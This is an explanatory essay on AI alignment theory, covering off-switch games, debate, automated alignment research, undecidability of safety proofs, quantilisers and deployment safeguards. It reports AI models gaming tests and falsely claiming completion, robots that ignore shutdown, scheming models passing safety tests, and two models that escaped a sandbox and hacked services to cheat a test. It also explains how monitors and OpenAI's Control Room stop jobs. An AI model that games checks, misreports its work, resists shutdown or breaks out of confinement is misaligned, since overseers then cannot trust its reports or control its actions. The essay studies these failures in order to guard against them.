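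In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a design still works when the AI is more or less capable than its designers assumed. A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the AI being too weak to get around a restriction, and robust to scaling down if it doesn't rely on the AI being highly capable. Garrabrant doubts that a design can keep working when the AI falls short, but thinks it may at least fail gracefully. Robustness to relative scale matters when one part of a system checks another, because the checker may fail if the other part becomes much stronger.

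Developers can address the worry about scaling down by testing whether an AI is comfortably above the level a design requires, provided they can measure the relevant skills. Testing doesn't help if the design requires the AI to settle questions that its data leave open.

### Acting on the wishes of imaginary people

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence with very wide autonomy should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where the wishes of these idealised people agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that these idealised people would know everything the AI knows and understand themselves perfectly.

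Nobody will ever meet the idealised people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, so no observation can show that it has predicted those wishes wrongly. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game can end. An AI that extrapolated the hunter-gatherer's wishes would have had to foresee interests that nobody yet had. It would also have had to decide which of his choices were mistakes, and his behaviour alone can't settle that.

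Garrabrant's example of a failure to scale down is a system that acts on predictions of people. If it stacks many predicted people, small errors may multiply until the system pursues an almost random goal. Suppose the AI idealises people in 30 rounds, and each round has a 3% chance of introducing a serious error that later rounds build on. The chance of avoiding any such error is about 40%. Later rounds might correct earlier ones, as scholars correct their predecessors, but the AI would have to predict those corrections accurately too.

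Requiring people to agree gives some protection. To use Arbital's example, an AI needs little skill to predict that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips. But one AI makes all the predictions, so a single mistake about human nature could lead it to predict agreement on something nobody would really want. The optimiser's curse adds to the danger if the AI searches through many plans for the one the idealised people would like best.

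An episode of the SSC Podcast describes two ways to succeed at alignment. Developers can make an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop it, or one that people can stop and redirect. Extrapolated volition is a plan of the first kind. An AI that got people's wishes wrong might see their protests as the views of people who know less than their idealised selves. Arbital presents the proposal as worth attempting only if one is "extremely confident" of being able to align an AI with a complicated target, so its supporters do not propose it for a fallible first attempt.

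### An AI that defers because it is unsure

An AI that knows it may be wrong has a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action. The robot can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human, who either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

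Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of costing her 20. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so proposing it is worth 7. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, proposing it is worth

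$$7(1-e)-6e=7-13e.$$

If her error rate is 20%, the expected value of asking her is 4.4, still much better than acting alone. If she guesses, it falls to 0.5, and the robot does better by acting alone. The two options are equal when her error rate is 6/13, or about 46%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always judges correctly, and gains whenever it thinks its planned action could turn out either good or bad. They also say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the child. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only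 if it is uncertain about what she wants.

As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer human errors.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value it expects from acting alone | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |

This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose it is 95% sure of actions that are good only 70% of the time, and the human errs 20% of the time. It expects 8.5 from acting alone and 7.4 from asking, so it doesn't ask. Acting alone actually yields an average of 1, while asking would have yielded 4.4. The strategy therefore allows the robot to be wrong about many actions, provided it knows how often it is wrong.

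Designers could deliberately make the robot less confident. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was more willing to defer but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. In a joke on the SSC Podcast, an AI makes paperclips but is unsure what colour people want. People argue that it should let them shut it down because it is uncertain. The AI asks for their favourite colour, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

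Even a human who reasons perfectly may lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

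| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code only when her computer runs version 2.0, and they average 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. Only code for 2.0 could crash the computer, and the assistant learns from her answer whether that code is safe to run.

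Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows everything relevant that it knows. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can even make the AI defer less. These results count against relying on a superintelligence to defer, since it would probably know more than its overseers about most things.

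### When the AI has the wrong model of its overseer

A robot that obeys every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proves that if people sometimes give poor orders, a robot that works out their preferences can do better by occasionally disobeying. The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might care about.

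A travel assistant might assume that people care only about price and journey time. If a customer with a bad back orders a slower, more expensive flight because it has more legroom, no weighting of price and journey time can explain her order, so the assistant books the cheap, fast flight instead. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out something people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary at first, but still ended up doing better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a model that is too complex.

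One proposed test is meant to detect when a robot's model leaves out something people care about. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model, given each order alone, would have led it to do the same. A model that includes everything people care about can usually find some preference that explains a single order, so if the robot's model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check reduced the losses from an incomplete model and did little harm when the model was complete.

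*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where a check of this kind fails. In the example, the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot watches a person repeatedly choose the good action, and its predictions all appear correct, but it then performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

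Carey also shows that uncertainty about people's wishes does not protect against an error in how the robot represents them. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error that leads the robot to think the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot then takes the risky action whatever the human says, because both values are better than 1. In 5% of cases the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2, so the average is negative.

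Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can choose whether to obey it, because the robot still expects to gain 54 by disobeying. If its programmers instead force it to shut down on command, the human can ask for the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9. But a faulty robot will still bypass the switch if it can find a way.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that people can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. Designers then have far less to get right. By contrast, relying on uncertainty alone requires the robot to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and exact reasoning about so many possibilities is intractable.

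### Finding the flaw in an argument

Debate is a strategy for supervising AI systems on problems that people can't check directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one system has written a long program and the other says a function contains a bug. They narrow the dispute until it depends on which version of a software library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the whole program.

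The honest debater has to find the flaw in the other's argument, which may be far harder than knowing that one exists. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. An honest debater who can't factor the number knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. The dishonest debater can then keep dividing whichever range the honest debater picks, and the judge will almost always end up looking at a small range that really contains no factors.

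The honest debater might convince the judge that searching for factors is much harder than checking the quick test, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate. They worry more about their experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments whose flaws were hard to locate, and the honest arguments were also long and complicated.

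Their recipe for such an argument starts with a wrong answer. The debater adds a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, then supports it with another claim of the same kind. If these chances are independent, ten such claims will almost certainly include a false one, and the debater doesn't need to know which one it is. More intelligent debaters can find subtler flaws, but they can also construct harder arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think no argument of either kind exists for many important decisions.

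*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question that a human can answer. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

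Suppose the prover divides a false argument into ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover uses the same trick again, the next estimate will be off by about one point, so the prover gains very little.

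Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always limit a dishonest prover in this way, on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's. But the bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 128 if the prover divides each claim into two, and more than ten billion if it divides each claim into ten.

The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover will lose with some correct arguments. It is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even if almost a sixth of all the studies turn out to be wrong. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to near-certain failure.

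When a correct argument is unstable, people lose a useful answer but do not accept a false one. That is a graceful way to fail. The guarantee still requires training to produce a good estimator and the human to answer the final question correctly. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and are now among the paper's authors.)

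### Handing alignment research to AI

If people can't work out how to align a superintelligence, they could build AI systems to do the research for them. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Such an AI could find any solution that people could have found.

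Leike points out that Anthropic's models became much better behaved during 2025 by the company's best measure, and that simple changes to training often fixed specific problems. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. He admits that the team made little progress that year on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, but he thinks researchers could work around this by having AI try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

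In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith similarly sees "a real shot" at doing so. He suggests first automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to help automate more conceptual work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) shows how far AI agents have come on the checkable part of alignment research. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct faults such as deception and flattery in other models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and tried to improve it. The best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results. According to Anthropic, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger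 and held up in an automated audit of longer conversations.

The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people could not. The faults also had established benchmarks, whereas Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging". The experiment is good evidence that AI can do research with a clear score, but much weaker evidence that it can judge what the scores mean.

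Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this judgement could go badly wrong even if no AI is scheming, which they define as secretly pursuing a hidden goal. Before releasing a new model, its developers need to estimate the probability that it is scheming. They can't safely release it to find out, so they have to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and readings of the model's internal activity.

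Suppose developers start with a 50% probability that the new model is scheming. Ten studies then test it. An honest model passes every test, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that lets any scheming model pass, the probability falls only to about 9%, and further studies with the same assumption will barely lower it.

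Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of the same AI to share more assumptions than human researchers do. Repeating an experiment, as Leike suggests, averages out random mistakes but not a bias that every copy has. One reader of Leike's essay adds that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. The same reader points out that even writing code involves dozens of small judgements, so people can't simply pick out the difficult ones to check.

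AI errors may also be harder to catch. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. Other errors may be too strange for reviewers to look for. For example, an agent might give a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. Suppose people make ten serious errors in 100 papers and reviewers catch eight, while AI makes only five and reviewers catch two. The AI papers would end up with three errors and the human papers with two, even though the AI made half as many.

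Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. Reviewers can catch many errors like these. Errors in judgements that have no test are more worrying, because alignment researchers may not get a chance to correct them. Physicists who believed in the aether, an invisible substance supposed to carry light, could abandon the idea after experiments and a better theory, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

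### Being right, or being no worse than people

An AI with wide autonomy to act on extrapolated values has to be right about what people want, because they may be unable to correct it. An AI that defers to its overseer out of uncertainty doesn't have to be right about that, but it has to judge correctly how its own reliability compares with the overseer's. A robot with a sign error in its goals will misjudge this however carefully it reasons. Debate requires the honest debater to keep up with a dishonest one and the judge to answer the last question correctly.

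Handing research over to AI requires only that the AI be no worse than the people it replaces, which is a much easier standard to meet than near-perfect competence. AI researchers will make mistakes, but so do human researchers, so this is not an objection by itself. The comparison has to include the mistakes that remain after review, and it has to cover judging safety as well as running experiments. Even if AI does as well as human researchers, that is enough only if the humans would have succeeded.

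AI researchers that are no worse than humans at each assessment can also make more mistakes per year because they work faster. Suppose both have a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model whenever they assess a new generation. If humans assess one generation a year and AI assesses ten, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year rises from 2% to 18%.

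## Can an AI system be proved safe before it acts?

A 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model would matter less if developers could prove the model safe. A proof would cover every situation that fits its assumptions, including those nobody had tested. Several papers use the halting problem to argue that advanced AI can never be proved safe. Most of the theorems they rely on are correct, but those theorems concern methods that would work for every possible program, and developers only need to check the programs they intend to run.

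### From halting to harm

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none does. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem does not apply to a program's length, and it is easy to check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

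*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people.

1. Take any program T that only calculates, so that running it hurts nobody, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

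Much the same steps, with another behaviour in place of the harm, prove Rice's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a perfect container for a superintelligence, meaning one that blocks its program whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program. In their view, even the best practical check would have some error rate, however small. But a checker that approves only programs with a valid proof of safety will never approve a harmful one if the proof's assumptions hold, though it will reject some harmless ones.

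### Proving one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers Alfonseca and colleagues with a comparison to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every statement. Engineers routinely work out what a particular program will do, and writing one that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which doubts that anyone can contain powerful AI, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

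Suppose a controller fills a tank 100 cm deep. Once a minute it reads the water level. If the reading is below 90 cm, it runs the pump for the next minute, and otherwise it switches the pump off. The pump raises the level by at most 5 cm a minute, so if the level is below 90 cm when the pump starts, it is still below 95 cm a minute later. If the level is 90 cm or more, the pump is off and the level doesn't rise. A tank that starts below 95 cm therefore never reaches 95 cm. This argument covers every future minute and every pattern of water use, which testing could not do.

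The controller is easy to reason about because it repeats one short step that always finishes. Proof becomes harder when a system can run other programs that nobody has seen. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the hardest problems, such as epidemics and poverty. Today's AI agents do write and run their own code, so a ban would make them much less useful, but a time limit would reduce their usefulness far less. If every program must stop within a million steps, another program can always check what it does by running it in isolation.

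*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from parts with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties. Ordinary neural networks suit this approach because they do a fixed number of simple operations for each answer and then stop. An agent that calls a network in a loop might never stop, so the design includes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

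A program can then answer any question about the system's behaviour by trying every input, but this may take far too long. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots has $2^{400}$ possible versions. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a second program, a judge, that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, though the defaults make the system less useful. They acknowledge that halting only makes it possible to check alignment, and that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

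### Every finite environment at once

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that requiring an AI system to halt doesn't solve the problem of verifying its safety. Exhaustive search can settle whether a system is safe in one fixed finite environment. But the problem is PSPACE-hard if the safety requirement can use a rich enough logical language, so the worst cases probably take too much computation. Whether a system is safe across all finite environments is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

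The second result is another form of the halting problem. Some finite world contains the complete record of a program's run exactly when the program stops, because only then is the record finite. A method for determining whether any given statement holds in every finite world could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops.

Proofs of particular statements are still possible. The argument about the tank works for all of the infinitely many possible tanks at least 95 cm deep.

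Gumbau Mezquita's boldest claim is about AI that rewrites itself. For some ways of rewriting, no program can tell, for every system, whether the next version will be as safe as the last. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. That doesn't follow. A controller could rewrite its pumping schedule every night forever and never overflow the tank, provided that every version obeys the 90 cm rule. More generally, a system could replace itself with any version that comes with a proof of safety, if a fixed checker accepts the proof. (By Löb's theorem, the checker's axioms can't establish their own soundness, so somebody has to trust them.)

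Another of the paper's theorems shows that for any given checker, some changing system can fool it at every stage. But the theorem covers only checkers that observe a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A proof about the tank starts from the controller's rule, so it doesn't depend on which readings anyone has tried.

### The worst system and the worst situation

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects many such results. Großmann acknowledges that they describe worst cases, so particular systems may still be easy to verify, but considers them the right basis for judging general guarantees, which must also hold in rare and difficult cases.

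This argument confuses two kinds of worst case. A guarantee must cover the worst situation a system could meet, such as the most awkward pattern of water use, while the theorems are about the worst system anyone could write. Developers can refuse to build a system they can't verify, so the important question is whether people can verify the most useful systems. They may not be able to verify today's large neural networks. Nobody designed the networks' internal structure to make proofs easy, and Großmann notes that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-hard.

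*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and claims that machine learning can't produce safe AI at all. Its proofs vary greatly in quality. The best is a standard hardness argument, which turns a propositional formula into a policy that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. The policy is therefore safe only if the formula is always true. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every formula.

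For a policy with $m$ bits of input, the proof applies when the tolerated error rate is below $2^{-m}$. A tolerance of one in a billion meets this condition only if the policy has fewer than 30 bits of input, and in that case a computer can simply try every input. Yao is wrong to say that this tolerance is low enough for any sufficiently complex system, because the threshold falls as the number of input bits grows.

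Yao also argues that safe settings of a neural network are infinitely rare, because a tiny change to any of them could make the network unsafe. That can be true only of settings exactly on the edge of safety, since settings that are safe by some margin stay safe if the change is small enough. In an experiment that Yao offers as support, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies were infinitely rare, there should have been none.

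The proof that training will never find a safe policy assumes that safe policies are rare in this way and that training paths miss such rare sets. Another proof assumes that only one policy is safe, then calculates the share of policies that are safe. Yao's theorem that no technique can align every policy has a simple counterexample, a technique that replaces any policy with one that always gives a safe default answer. The remaining result is a worst-case hardness result like the ones Großmann collects.

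### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general method with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the tank example, the model includes the pump's maximum rate, the specification is that the tank never overflows, and the verifier checks the argument about 90 and 95 cm.

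The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. It also doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. A model for a self-driving car could allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to a certain speed, and the proof would have to cover all of those movements.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed a version of this approach in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, AI would extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify. Engineers would also prove properties of the hardware, from sensors to processors, because attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware. Early uses could be narrow, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

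Gumbau Mezquita objects that if one AI checks another, something must check the checker, and so on without end. Proofs largely avoid this problem because it doesn't matter who wrote them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, even if nobody understands the proof or the system it describes.

Finding the proof used to be the hard part. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and hoped AI could automate it. By November 2026, AI could do much of it, as Claude's work on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and on the verified proof checker con-leche had shown. Con-leche is the more relevant precedent because it is a working program with a proof about its own code.

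Both projects began with an exact statement of what to prove. Some software tasks also come with one. For example, when an AI translates a program from the programming language C into Rust, the new program must do what the old one did. Nobody has written an exact statement of "never harms anyone", so making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve that part of the problem.

### When the sensor sticks

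Now suppose the tank's sensor sticks at 60 cm. The controller keeps the pump running, and if nobody draws any water, the tank overflows in just over eight minutes. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its assumption that the reading equals the water level is now false.

Engineers can weaken that assumption. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 3 cm, the same argument shows that the level stays below 98 cm. If the controller has two such sensors and uses the higher reading, the level stays below 98 cm even if one fails completely. But a power surge might freeze both readings at once. Melo and colleagues discuss a similar failure in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water. Once the water overflows, the fill level may be impossible to measure, so they suggest limiting how long the system can run. If the pump must stop after 18 minutes in total,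 it can raise the level of an empty tank by at most 90 cm, whatever the sensor shows. That proof depends on the pump's maximum rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee can include the chance that its model is wrong, in reply to critics who say the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. If that chance is at most one in a million at each step, a controller that acts once a minute has at least about a 59% chance of staying safe for a year, which is too low for a dangerous plant. The guarantee also requires a trustworthy estimate of how often the model will be wrong, which is hardest to get for failures that nobody has thought of.

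They also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to be seriously dangerous, people should be able to build a sufficiently accurate model of it. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to know enough to make one plan work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that people can examine them.

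The specification can be wrong too. A controller that never turns the pump on also meets the requirement that the tank must not overflow. If the tank cools a furnace, letting it run dry could be far worse than letting it overflow. Engineers can add a minimum level once they notice the omission, but sometimes nobody could have known the missing fact. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time, but then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction.

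## How can an AI system be made safe if it will go on making mistakes?

When nobody can foresee a mistake, as when a new pathogen makes protein research dangerous, safety depends on how much harm the mistake can do and whether people can still correct it. Engineers have long designed systems to limit the harm from failures they can't rule out. A lift, for example, has a brake that grips the rails if the cable snaps.

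### Choosing from the top 1%

An agent that always picks the best-looking plan is very vulnerable to the optimiser's curse. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, proposed a milder agent called a quantiliser. It starts from a range of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans human traders might make, ranks those plans by its own estimate of their value, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

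Suppose $q$ is 1%. The quantiliser is then 100 times as likely as an ordinary trader to choose any given plan in the top 1%, and it never chooses any other plan. Since no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely, no kind of harm does either. In general,

$$\text{expected harm}\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\times\text{expected harm of ordinary behaviour}.$$

If one in a million ordinary plans would crash the market, the quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance of crashing it. This limit holds even for harms that nobody thought to mention to the agent, and no matter how wrong the agent's estimates are.

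A smaller $q$ gives better plans but a weaker limit. The table assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate and that the value of ordinary plans follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plans the agent picks from | Average value | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary plans | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
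| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.0001% | 4.9 | no limit |

The same arithmetic limits how often a quantiliser succeeds. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% of plans will find a cure at most one time in ten million. Quantilisers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well.

The limit also applies only to a single choice among complete plans. An agent that quantilises each step separately can multiply the risk at every step. If a crash requires three unusual trades in a row, it can become up to $100^3$, or a million, times as likely.

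*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that a broad class of decision-makers, including quantilisers, tends to seek power. Its proof has the quantiliser start from a range of equally likely outcomes. If an agent can reach most outcomes only by staying switched on and keeping its options open, then for most goals those outcomes will tend to make up most of the top 1%. But people don't choose evenly among all possible outcomes. Few traders try to take over the stock exchange, so a quantiliser that starts from traders' plans would rarely try to either.

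The weak point is that developers would have to learn the range of ordinary behaviour from data. If their model of traders wrongly assigned market-crashing plans a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the limit on the chance of choosing such a plan at 1% would rise to one in ten.

### Planning for the worst

An agent can also be cautious by planning for the worst case among the models that its evidence hasn't ruled out. The proof for a self-driving car uses this idea by allowing for every way a pedestrian might walk. Infra-Bayesianism develops it into a general theory of learning and choice. According to adamShimi, a writer on the AI Alignment Forum, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel created the theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth.

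An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of possible environments, so it can leave some matters open. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of a string in which every second digit is 0. An agent can learn this pattern and rely on it without having a view about the other digits. When it chooses an action, it assumes that an imaginary opponent, "Murphy", will pick the worst environment in the set.

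Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients, while the evidence on another is consistent with any cure rate between 40% and 90%. An agent that plans for the worst chooses the first and can count on 60%. An agent that considers every rate in the range equally likely chooses the second, for an expected 65%. The cautious agent gives up five percentage points of expected cure rate in return for a guarantee, which holds only if the true rate lies in the range.

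Planning for the worst case can paralyze an agent. If almost anything remains possible, every action might end in disaster, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Infra-Bayesian agents can often avoid this because they have a prior over many hypotheses and assume the worst only within each one.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to leave its building to do a job worth 1, when staying in is worth 0. It gives 99% of its weight to a hypothesis under which the job goes well, and 1% to one that allows a disaster worth −100. If the disaster could strike anywhere, it lowers the expected value of both options by 1, to −0.01 for going out and −1 for staying in, so the agent goes out. But if the disaster could strike only outside, going out is still worth −0.01 while staying in is worth 0, so the agent never leaves. This is another case of the dogmatic prior, and it shows that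 planning for the worst still requires a sensible prior. An agent stuck in this way could let a person go first, as the Mentee agent does with its mentor.

Companies sometimes have to take precautions without knowing whether a model is dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's "critical" threshold, at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives this as one of two reasons OpenAI paused some of its training.

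### Stopping in time

A mistake does less harm if someone notices it early. Suppose a new model has a fault that harms one user in 1,000. Releasing it to a million people at once would harm about 1,000 of them, while releasing it to 10,000 people first would harm about ten, whose complaints would probably reveal the fault. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 would have only about a 10% chance of affecting anyone at that stage. A small release would also miss faults that appear only when everyone uses a system at once, as when many trading programs sell together.

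OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, test environments cut off from the outside world. When its staff start to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When it releases a model to the public, it adds protection against misuse.

Sandboxes can fail too. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of one during a test of their hacking skills and reached the internet. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that they then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on the test. They also hacked four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

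The models would have done no damage if they had accepted a low score. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code would require its own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Such rules will work only if training makes models follow them and a model can recognise when it is about to break one.

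Failing a task can cause harm. An agent that gives up halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave both the old and new systems unusable. It can avoid this by copying all the records, checking the copy, and only then deleting the originals. Until that last step, anyone can stop the agent without losing data.

In the off-switch game, the robot could choose whether to leave its switch alone. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop models in its research regardless of what the models choose. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the steps.

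1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of a model in training.
2. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

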